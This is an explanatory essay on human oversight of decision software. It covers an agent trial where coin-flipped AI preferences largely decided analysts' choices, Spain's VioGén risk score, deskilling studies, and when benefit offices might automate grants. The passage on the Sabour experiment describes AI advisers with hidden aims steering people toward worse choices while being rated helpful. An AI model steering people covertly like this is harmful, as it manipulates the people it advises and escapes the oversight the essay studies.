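These figures suggest both kinds of efficiency gain, better work and less time. But the 11 analysts had chosen not to use AI. They may have been less experienced programmers or less interested in the task, and might have made more errors even with the agent. The gap is too wide to be luck alone, but it's unclear how much of it the agent caused. The 86 percent figure doesn't have this weakness, because the agent's preferences were assigned by coin flip.

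If the gain is real, the cooperative's board gets a sounder analysis 25 minutes sooner, and the analysis's conclusion depends largely on a coin toss. An office could reasonably cite the trial as a reason to let its analysts use agents, but it couldn't also argue that the agents need little oversight because the analysts make the judgment calls.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), twenty professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

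In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). This may be because experts are good at looking for errors, and a preference between two defensible options isn't an error. Cornelißen similarly argues that software teams' reviews would miss this kind of influence if they only looked for errors.

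### Spain's risk score for domestic violence

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to make decisions on which someone's life depends. It estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. Police fill in a questionnaire, with items such as whether the aggressor has an addiction and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. The system then gives one of five results, from negligible to extreme risk (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024).

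The officer then chooses from a set of protective measures tied to that level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that police occasionally check discreetly on women with the lowest scores, while those with the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at their home. The officer also sends the score to prosecutors and judges, so it can influence the people who might otherwise correct a police mistake.

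Officers may overrule the score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they kept it in 95 percent of cases. That figure predates a January 2025 overhaul that abolished the "no risk" category and made police enter more detail about victims (Spain in English, 2025).

Very different officers could all agree with the machine's scores 95 percent of the time, so that rate does not prove that they have stopped deciding. Each of the three invented groups below changes 50 scores in 1,000.

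| Wrong scores | Wrong scores officers correct | Right scores officers spoil | Wrong scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

The first group is perfect, the second does only harm, and the third defers far too often. We can tell them apart only if we know which scores were wrong.

It is hard to find out whether a risk score for violence was right. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports one killing, which can't prove that "medium" was the wrong score, since some women at medium risk will be attacked even if the system estimates risk perfectly. Scores that are too high are also hard to detect. If police guard a woman and nobody attacks her, they can't tell from the records whether her score was too high or the guard kept her safe.

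The evidence about the system as a whole is mixed. Spanish government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent, though better policing and new laws could have contributed. The head of the family and women's unit of the National Police in Malaga told the BBC that the system helps officers follow each case very precisely. But Eticas found that it gives too little weight to psychological violence and systematically gave lower scores to women without children whose partners later killed them. If Eticas is right, officers had good reason to overrule some of the scores they accepted. A police force could learn more by having a second officer assess a sample of cases without seeing the score, then investigating the disagreements.

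The EDPS proposes that, as a precaution, organisations that don't yet have such evidence should presume a system is operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and oversee it accordingly. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided what happened to suspects but frequently followed the tool. The presumption resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, and it seems sensible because nobody has to prove first that the officers were wrong to agree with the tool.

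### Facts, priors and values

Most research on whether people rely too much on machines assumes that each decision has a right answer. When one exists, deferring to a more accurate machine is often wise, and the review formula can show when a person's check helps. Herdağdelen and colleagues studied decisions with no single right answer, where the evidence supports more than one option and the choice depends on a person's assumptions. The formula doesn't apply to these decisions because a reviewer has no errors to catch or correct outputs to spoil.

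The four choices lack an answer for different reasons, though. The choice of comparison method depends partly on how the enrolled farms would have changed without the service, which nobody can observe. People have to rely on a prior, meaning what they believed before seeing the data. An agent trained on a great deal of agricultural research might well have a better prior than an analyst who is new to farming, so deferring to the agent could be reasonable.

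The choice of weights depends on whether the cooperative cares more about its members or its total output. Reading about farming can't settle that, and the analyst has no special claim to settle it either, because the cooperative belongs to its members and the board answers to them. An analyst who picks the weights without telling the board has taken a decision from it, whether or not an agent suggested them.

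A VioGén score mixes questions of fact with questions of value. The likelihood of another attack is a question of fact, but how likely it must be before police guard someone's home depends on values and on how many officers there are. The criticism that the system undervalues psychological violence could mean that such violence predicts physical attacks better than the system allows, which more data could test. It could also mean that victims deserve protection from psychological violence even if no physical attack follows, which is a value judgment that more data could not settle.

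Whether the benefits office should excuse a debt because the claimant was caring for a dying parent is mostly a value choice. Suppose caseworkers decide 200 such requests a month and follow the software's recommendations as closely as the analysts did. If a supplier's update reversed those recommendations, about 144 of the 200 decisions (72 percent) would change, even though the rules and the claimants' circumstances had stayed the same.

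Leaving such choices to people has its own problems, because their politics influence what they choose. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' attitudes to immigration were a major reason their estimates differed. In the paper's experiment, adding an anti-immigration belief to two AI agents' instructions barely changed their average estimates, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for one agent. This suggests that an agent could sometimes protect an analysis from its author's prejudices.

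But the disagreement among those researchers also showed readers that the answer depended on contestable choices. If every team uses an agent that picks the same options in 91 percent of runs, the teams will tend to agree, and readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers worry about this false consensus.

### Is being persuaded a loss of control?

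When a colleague's good argument changes someone's mind, we don't usually say the colleague made the decision. The agent in the trial argued honestly, and both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". If they were persuaded, they may still have made the decision themselves.

When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices in writing, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The written justifications don't show whether the analysts made the decision themselves, because people convinced by the agent's arguments would repeat them, but so would people who accepted its choice without much thought and needed something to write down.

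People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. In a study described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. The Anthropic trial had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show whether an AI agent sways people more than a confident colleague would.

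Still, the coin flip makes it hard to say that good reasons decided the matter, since there were good reasons for both options and each analyst mostly heard those for one. Cornelißen reports that in 39 percent of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They weren't necessarily being lazy. If an adviser seems impartial, its silence about the other option suggests that there is little to say for it. But the analysts mistook a one-sided adviser for an impartial one. They were like a judge who hears only one side's lawyer and doesn't know that there is another. Even if the judge follows the argument perfectly and keeps every formal power, whoever silenced the other lawyer has probably decided the case.

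The analysts could still stop or reverse the agent's choices. When the agent opposed a view they already held, they kept it 40 percent of the time. They had much less power to shape the analysis, because they often didn't know there was a choice to make. Persuasion therefore seems compatible with human control when a person has heard the serious alternatives, or at least knows that the adviser is arguing for one side. Otherwise, much of the control passes to whoever set the adviser's preference, even if every argument the adviser gives is true.

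An adviser designed to steer people toward a worse choice can be just as hard to notice. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones, and some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option roughly fivefold to eightfold, yet between 76 and 87 percent of participants called them helpful. The researchers could detect the steering because they had built a best answer into each decision. An office making a value choice would have no best answer to check against and no complaints from its staff to alert it.

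### Keeping the choice with the person

Writing down their own view before asking the machine, a common suggestion, didn't help people in the heart-sound study. The Anthropic trial offers a little indirect evidence on value choices. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 points, somewhat less than its 72-point effect overall. But these analysts volunteered their views, so they may have been more independent to begin with.

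Cornelißen reports that the researchers also suggest having agents present the best argument for each option. This addresses the trial's main problem more directly, since the analysts would at least learn that there was a choice. The trial didn't test it, because every analyst's agent favoured one side. An agent could still write a livelier case for the option it favours. In experiments, a program that adapts its advice, sometimes withholding the answer, has improved people's decisions, but the tasks had a right answer.

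Another possibility is to match the adviser's values to the user's. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built three advisers from each participant's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. People who check advice by asking whether they agree with the answer can miss a difference in reasons. A caseworker and the software may both excuse a debt, the caseworker because the claimant was caring for a parent and the software because the sum is too small to be worth collecting. Their decisions will differ when the next carer owes a large sum. Even a perfect match with the caseworker's values might be the wrong aim, since the office should apply the same policy whoever handles the file.

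Some remedies depend less on people staying alert. Turner wants analysts to be able to explain how their conclusions might change if they had made different choices. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all. If 15 of the 16 put the cooperative's gain above the threshold, the choices hardly affect the conclusion. If only eight do, the board should see that and decide which farms and which kind of productivity it cares about.

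The benefits office could also repeat the trial with its own caseworkers. It could use 200 old requests to excuse a debt, so that no claimant is affected, and have the software argue for excusing the debt in a random half and against it in the rest. If caseworkers excused 55 percent of the debts in the first half and 45 percent in the second, they would be making most of these decisions themselves. If they excused 86 percent and 14 percent, the software would be making most of them, even if caseworkers signed the files.

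## Do assisted people learn or lose skill?

Caseworkers may be gaining or losing the ability to make decisions themselves, whether or not they mostly follow the software today. The case for supervising teaching tools lightly depends on people learning from them and so becoming better at checking the machine. Bainbridge and later critics of automation expect skills to fade when a machine does the work. Experiments can test both predictions, but many measure something other than whether people gain or lose skill.

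### Why the tool has to be off

Suppose a caseworker gets 8 percent of claims wrong when working alone and 4 percent wrong with the office's software. A year later, the caseworker still gets 4 percent wrong with the software. Working alone, they might now get only 5 percent wrong because they have learned the rules better, or 12 percent wrong because they have forgotten many of them. The office's records would look the same in both cases, because the software supplies most of the answers. The office could find out which had happened only by testing the caseworker without the software.

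Psychologists have long distinguished how well people perform during practice from what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that data on assisted work can't show whether people are forming skills.

A test without the tool also needs a baseline. If trainees get 20 percent of claims wrong in their first week and 12 percent after three months with the software, the software seems to have taught them something. But if trainees who never used it get down to 8 percent, it has held them back. People can therefore end up with less skill by losing an ability they had or by never gaining one they would otherwise have gained. Experiments on students and novices mostly measure missed learning. Deskilling in the strict sense requires people who were already good at the task.

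### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high school students in Turkey two kinds of AI help with mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of full solutions. A control group practised with textbooks and class notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

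| | Practice problems, compared with the control group | Exam without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Harm largely gone |

Practice scores overstated how much mathematics students learned with both AI tools. In practice, students using GPT Base did better than students without AI, and those using GPT Tutor did much better. In the exam, the GPT Base students did worse than students who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor students lost their advantage. Bastani and colleagues explain that students used GPT Base, the plain chatbot, as a "crutch", so they got through the problems without practising the steps they would need later.

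The guarded tutor mostly prevented harm, which is a much weaker result than teaching better than a textbook. Unlike the plain chatbot, it was also given the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers. The students used GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model would make fewer mistakes. Copying its answers would raise practice scores even more, but it wouldn't prepare students for the exam.

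### Programmers learning a new library

Adults with a professional interest in learning can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

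Anthropic reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The overall gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the control group's score, so it is proportionally larger than the 17 percent drop among the Turkish students. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some in the AI group lost time writing to the assistant, asking it up to 15 questions.

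Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| What people did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
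| Began by themselves, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find and fix their errors | 31 min | 24% |

People who handed everything to the AI finished about five minutes faster than the control group but scored 28 points lower on the quiz. Using the AI to fix errors was the slowest approach and the worst for learning, so people who learned less didn't always work faster. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by running into errors and solving them alone, which would explain why people who had the AI fix their errors learned so little.

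The table can't show that asking questions causes learning. Only 26 people had the assistant, so each row describes just a handful of them. They also chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. The overall gap is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, but they gave the quiz immediately afterwards and didn't test whether the gap lasted.

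In some jobs, a loss of this size could erase nearly all the benefit of having a person check a machine. In the earlier example where the benefits office's software gets 10 percent of claims wrong, reviewers catch 250 errors a month and add 180. If a new generation of reviewers were a quarter worse at spotting errors, they would catch about 188 and still add 180, so the net reduction in errors would fall from 70 a month to about 8. Quiz scores may not translate into catch rates this directly.

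### Experienced doctors after the AI arrives

The best-known evidence that people lose existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

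Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the results. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Working unaided, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

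The study had no randomised comparison between doctors who used AI and doctors who didn't, so something besides AI use may have changed. More of the earlier patients were women and fewer had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. Budzyń's team also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

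Three months also seems too short for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have changed how they searched for adenomas. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking it. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker might search less thoroughly even when there is no marker.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

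| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps only while the AI was on. In the last phase, without it, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted figure for that phase, 36.3 percent, could be mistaken for partial learning because the doctors who had found the most polyps at the start did a larger share of the examinations. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps with the AI, and their performance showed no measurable decline afterwards.

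The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the tool. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival research groups. The results also conflict less than the headlines do. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so a loss of 15 or 20 percent in the odds would fit both studies. The studies also measured different growths, and a doctor who searches less carefully may mainly miss the small ones that the Norwegian measure left out.

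The Norwegian trial is weak evidence on whether AI slows learning. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group's examinations in that phase also came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, and no comparison group shows how much the doctors would have improved over that time without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. In a published reply to letters about that study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems about right.

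If the Polish effect is real, trials may also overstate the benefits of AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI on some patients may have made doctors worse at examining others without it. If this had lowered the unaided rate by 6 points, the true gain would be 2 points instead of 8. Nobody has shown that this happened, and checking would require finding out who did the unaided examinations in each trial.

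Other doctors questioned whether the loss of skill reported in the Polish study is always bad. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of results with and without it, since a combined figure could rise while unaided skill was falling.

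### A program that learns when to help

The evidence of harm comes mostly from tools that people could use as they liked or that always marked the answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to design better help in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, mentioned earlier for its effect on accuracy, learns when to give, explain or withhold an answer. People in the study chose between two sets of exercises for fictitious patients. For each patient, the program picked one of four kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

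The program learned from the decisions of 142 earlier participants by trying to maximise a reward:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd.

Here p records whether the person got the current decision right, and d records whether they later got an unaided question right. The weight λ sets how much the later question counts. The researchers trained one version for accuracy (λ = 0) and another for learning (λ = 1).

In both experiments, people made better decisions with the accuracy version than with a standard tool that always recommended and explained an answer. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard got 75 percent right with its help, compared with 59 percent alone and 71 percent for the AI. But the researchers gave it information that no real office could provide, which was whether the AI's recommendation was correct for each patient, and it learned to hold back the wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues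 acknowledge that this isn't realistic. A working system would have to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and its estimates would sometimes be bad.

The learning version mostly didn't work. On the unaided questions afterwards, it beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. There was no such difference in the larger experiment, and the learning version didn't beat the standard tool in either one. Neither experiment had a group that practised without AI, so they can't show whether any version taught more than plain practice would have.

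The second experiment also compared the standard tool with one that gave only explanations. People who don't enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanations alone, but also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Both could happen because the AI's explanation in those cases was true but didn't address the person's main goal. For a man who mainly wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running would push him as hard as he could manage. Someone could learn this about running and still choose the wrong exercise for him.

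### Explaining the mistake a person would make

The clearest evidence of learning came from a different approach, contrastive explanation, which compares the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have chosen, where an ordinary explanation only gives reasons for the AI's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a model of the choices laypeople usually make. If most people would suggest pilates to someone trying to lose weight, the program explained why running was better.

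The 628 participants picked one of seven exercises for each fictitious patient. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help the researchers had assigned them, then five more alone. The table gives their accuracy, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

| Help during the 14 questions | Unaided accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 39% |
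| Recommendation contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a predicted human answer | 47% |

People learned more from the contrast with a predicted answer than from ordinary explanations or with no help, and the researchers could be fairly confident of both differences. People were also about as accurate while using it, getting 56 percent right compared with 58 percent with ordinary explanations. A tool can therefore recommend an answer and still teach, at least for a few minutes. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether the gain lasted, and they studied paid online participants on a task with many easy facts to learn.

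At the benefits office, an ordinary explanation for granting a claim might list the claimant's rent, income and household. A contrastive explanation would be that many caseworkers would refuse the claim because there is no payslip, but the rules also accept bank statements. This is shorter and addresses the misunderstanding that would have led to a wrong refusal.

Even these participants didn't become good at spotting the AI's errors. They followed its wrong recommendations 58 percent of the time, as often as people given ordinary explanations. People's sense of their own competence was also unrelated to how much they had learned, so an office would learn very little by asking its caseworkers whether a tool was teaching them.

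### Telling people where to look

A tool can also flag that a decision deserves care without giving the answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move. The players also played games without AI.

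Showing players the best move helped most with that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect, and think that being given the move reduced players' effort and broke their train of thought. Players may also not have understood the position the move led to, because they lacked the plan that someone who finds a strong move usually has. Warning players that a moment was important helped less with that move, but they also did better on later ones.

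These were later moves in the same games, so the study measures a short-lived effect, not whether anyone became a better player. The result is still relevant to work that takes several steps. If the office's software tells a caseworker to ask for a tenancy agreement, the caseworker may not know what to do when the agreement names a different tenant. If the software only marked the tenancy as worth checking, the caseworker would have to work out why and might be better prepared for the reply.

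A warning helps only people who can act on it. For expert players, a warning alone provided more than 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the move. Weaker players got less of that benefit from a warning and often needed more explicit help. New caseworkers, who most need to learn, may therefore gain least from a tool that only gives warnings.

### Finding out whether the advice was right

In all these designs, the person still has to find out whether the advice was good. Berger and colleagues think this explains much of the disappointing results in research on people working with AI. Suppose an explanation shows that the software relied on a wage record. A caseworker who later learns how such claims turned out can work out that the software is reliable on regular wages but poor on self-employment. Without that feedback, the explanation doesn't let them tell good advice from advice that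 only sounds good.

Their re-analysis of 74 studies, described earlier, fits this account. Synergy between people and AI was negative when people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes, and may have been positive when they had both. The two conditions differed by 0.60 standard deviations (95 percent credible interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

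Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, against 148 with explanations alone. The direction of the result held when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies, such as the type of task. But they stress that it is only a correlation, and the studies that provided feedback may also have used tasks on which people and AI work well together.

The synergy scores also all come from people who were using the AI, so they can't show that anyone got better at the task itself. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to agree with a better-performing AI if they had informative signals. A caseworker could learn this without learning more about benefit rules. Learning when to trust an AI is valuable for someone who will always have it, but doesn't help when the AI is unavailable.

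### When accuracy now and skill later pull apart

The harmful designs let people finish the task without doing the part they needed to learn. The plain chatbot solved the student's problem, and the coding assistant found the programmer's error. The more promising designs leave some of that work to the person or explain the specific mistake the person was about to make. These features matter more than whether the tool gives answers, since the contrastive program always gave one and people still learned. Feedback on outcomes probably helps too, though the evidence is indirect.

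The quickest way to get a decision right differs most from the best way to learn when the software is much better than the person. A trainee who copies good software will serve today's claimant well but learn little. The benefits office can estimate whether teaching would prevent more mistakes than it causes. Suppose a trainee makes mistakes on 4 percent of claims with a tool that simply gives the answer, but still on 12 percent when working alone. With a teaching tool, the trainee's error rate is 6 percent for six months, but their unaided rate falls to 8 percent. At 300 claims a month, the teaching tool causes 36 extra mistakes. It then prevents 4 mistakes for every 100 claims the trainee decides alone, so the trainee would have to decide 900 claims without the software, or three months' work, before claimants as a whole were better off.

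Most caseworkers may never do that much unaided work, so it is reasonable to favour accuracy now for them. But the office relies on the unaided skill of the people who review the software or would replace it in a breakdown. They could practise on old claims that investigators have already checked, instead of on live ones as suggested earlier. No claimant would suffer from their mistakes, and they would find out at once whether they were right.

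## When less control is defensible, worked through one case

The benefits office still has to decide what to hand over to its software. Supporters of automation and people who worry about accountability or dependence could probably agree on a list of conditions, because most of the conditions require each side to prove what it assumes. Both sides should be willing to measure what they claim, whether that is how much better the software is or how many claimants the reviewers protect.

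### Conditions both sides could accept

| Condition | Argument that requires it | What would show that the office meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a measured advantage over the present human process | Better outcomes | Software and caseworkers decide the same random claims separately, and investigators settle the disagreements |
| The check that the office removes adds little | Better outcomes, and accountability if the check also gives claimants reasons or a hearing | Measured rates at which reviewers catch errors and spoil correct decisions |
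| The office can find errors and reverse them | Better outcomes and accountability | Thorough investigation of random claims, including refusals that nobody appealed |
| Someone has the power and the duty to answer | Accountability | A named manager who has suspended the software at least once, if only in a drill |
| Claimants have a usable appeal | Accountability | The share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and how long they wait |
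| Staff keep their skill | Dependence | Regular tests without the software |
| The office has a tested way to restore human control | Dependence | A drill with the software switched off |
| If a tool claims to teach, people perform better without it | Learning | Trainees who used the tool do better alone than trainees who never had it |

The conditions can be looser where mistakes do little harm. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) would let an agency use simple accuracy checks to test software that digitises documents, but want field experiments and continuous monitoring for software that decides claims.

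An agency can't show that software does better than its staff unless it knows how well the staff do. Ho and colleagues report that American agencies handled nearly half of their food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice, so software could make many mistakes and still be an improvement. Agencies also need to measure savings after staff start using the software. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a program that prepared food assistance renewals for its workers, and average decision times rose. Officials thought that poorly trained workers mistrusted the program and repeated its work.

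Courts are a poor substitute for a manager who must answer for the software. After Michigan's fraud system accused nearly 40,000 people, a federal court refused to let the victims sue as a group because they had lost different things in different ways. Four plaintiffs continued with their own claims, and an appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were immune. A state court found that the untested system had violated Michigan's constitution, but its ruling came years after the accusations.

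A right to appeal can be of little use if decisions come late. In *Another Audit Finds Evers’ Handling Of UI Is A Disaster*, written for a conservative think tank, Dittrich (2021) cites a state audit that found Wisconsin decided only 17.5 percent of unemployment appeals within the 45 days that federal rules allow. Illinois and Minnesota decided about 70 percent in that time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that an agency shouldn't shift too much of the burden of correcting a mistake onto the applicant. At the benefits office, a caseworker should therefore call the employer about a missing payslip before asking the claimant for proof.

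Testing the condition on teaching would take 1,000 hours, which is fairly little work. Suppose ten trainees use a teaching tool for six months and ten similar trainees don't, and each then decides 100 old claims alone. If the tool lowers the unaided error rate from 12 to 8 percent, the trainees who used it will make about 80 mistakes and the others about 120. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large unless the trainees differ a lot from one another. Until the office has run this test, it has no reason to supervise a tool less because the tool teaches.

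### Why grants and refusals differ

The office can treat grants and refusals differently. Suppose the software would grant 7,000 of the month's 10,000 claims and refuse 3,000, and gets 4 percent of each wrong. That makes 280 wrongful grants and 120 wrongful refusals. As in earlier examples, a wrongful grant costs the public 300 euros and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant 1,500. Also as before, reviewers with three minutes per claim catch 25 percent of errors and wrongly change 2 percent of correct decisions.

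| What reviewers check | Errors they catch | Correct decisions they spoil | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 grants | 70 wrongful grants | 134, which become wrongful refusals | 180,000 euros more |
| 3,000 refusals | 30 wrongful refusals | 58, which become wrongful grants | 27,600 euros less |

Checking grants does harm because reviewers sometimes wrongly overturn a grant to someone who qualifies. Reviews would prevent more harm than they cause only if reviewers wrongly overturned fewer than about one correct grant in 480. The office therefore has a good reason to stop reviewing grants even if its reviewers are much more careful than these figures assume.

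The other conditions also favour automating grants. Audits find wrongful grants much more easily than wrongful refusals, and claimants who get the full amount rarely need reasons or an appeal. The office can end a wrongful grant by stopping next month's payment, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may lose their home before anyone corrects the mistake.

Several governments already work this way. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, Social Security Scotland lets a computer award benefits such as the Scottish Child Payment when an applicant meets the criteria, and passes everyone else to a caseworker. Canada's immigration department is stricter. Its AI tools can approve part of a straightforward visa application but can't refuse one or even recommend refusal, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. Similarly, *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating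 humanitarian aid, says its system "may not reject anyone on its own."

An agency can still automate a great many decisions under such a rule. Finnish Customs made about 13.7 million decisions in 2024 and automated 98 percent of them, almost always because it was accepting what the customer had declared. But most customs declarations are routine, and a benefits office would send a much larger share of its decisions to staff.

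Finnish law is looser. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), a decision by the agency that supports Finland's employment services, explains that an authority may also automate an unfavourable decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgment and the person can demand full redress. The right to redress protects wronged people only if they use it. In Wisconsin, about 20 percent of people denied unemployment benefits appealed, according to local broadcaster TMJ4. An office that relied on appeals would have to find out how many of the rest had a good case, which this figure doesn't show.

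### What counts as a clear grant

A grant is clear only if the claimant gets the full amount, the records agree and the rules require no judgment. A payment that omits a disability supplement is partly a refusal, so it should go to a caseworker. Claims from the 1,000 people with irregular earnings should also go to a caseworker, because the software makes more mistakes on these claims than caseworkers do and so doesn't meet the condition of a measured advantage.

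The office must also bear the cost of its own wrongful grants, here about 84,000 euros a month. If it reclaimed the money from honest claimants a year later, they would owe a debt they couldn't pay, as happened to many Dutch parents. Dishonest claimants may learn which answers produce an instant payment, and for that reason alone the office would need to keep checking random grants.

Sending refusals to a person doesn't guarantee that the person decides them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a public description of Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' benefit decisions. The description promises that caseworkers have the final say, which the paper calls "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may believe that the software just applies the law. At the benefits office, they may also assume that any claim the software didn't grant is bad.

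The office could reduce this danger by telling caseworkers only which fact the software couldn't confirm, for example because a payslip was missing, and never showing them "refuse". Caseworkers must also be free to grant. When Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers between 2014 and 2019, advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

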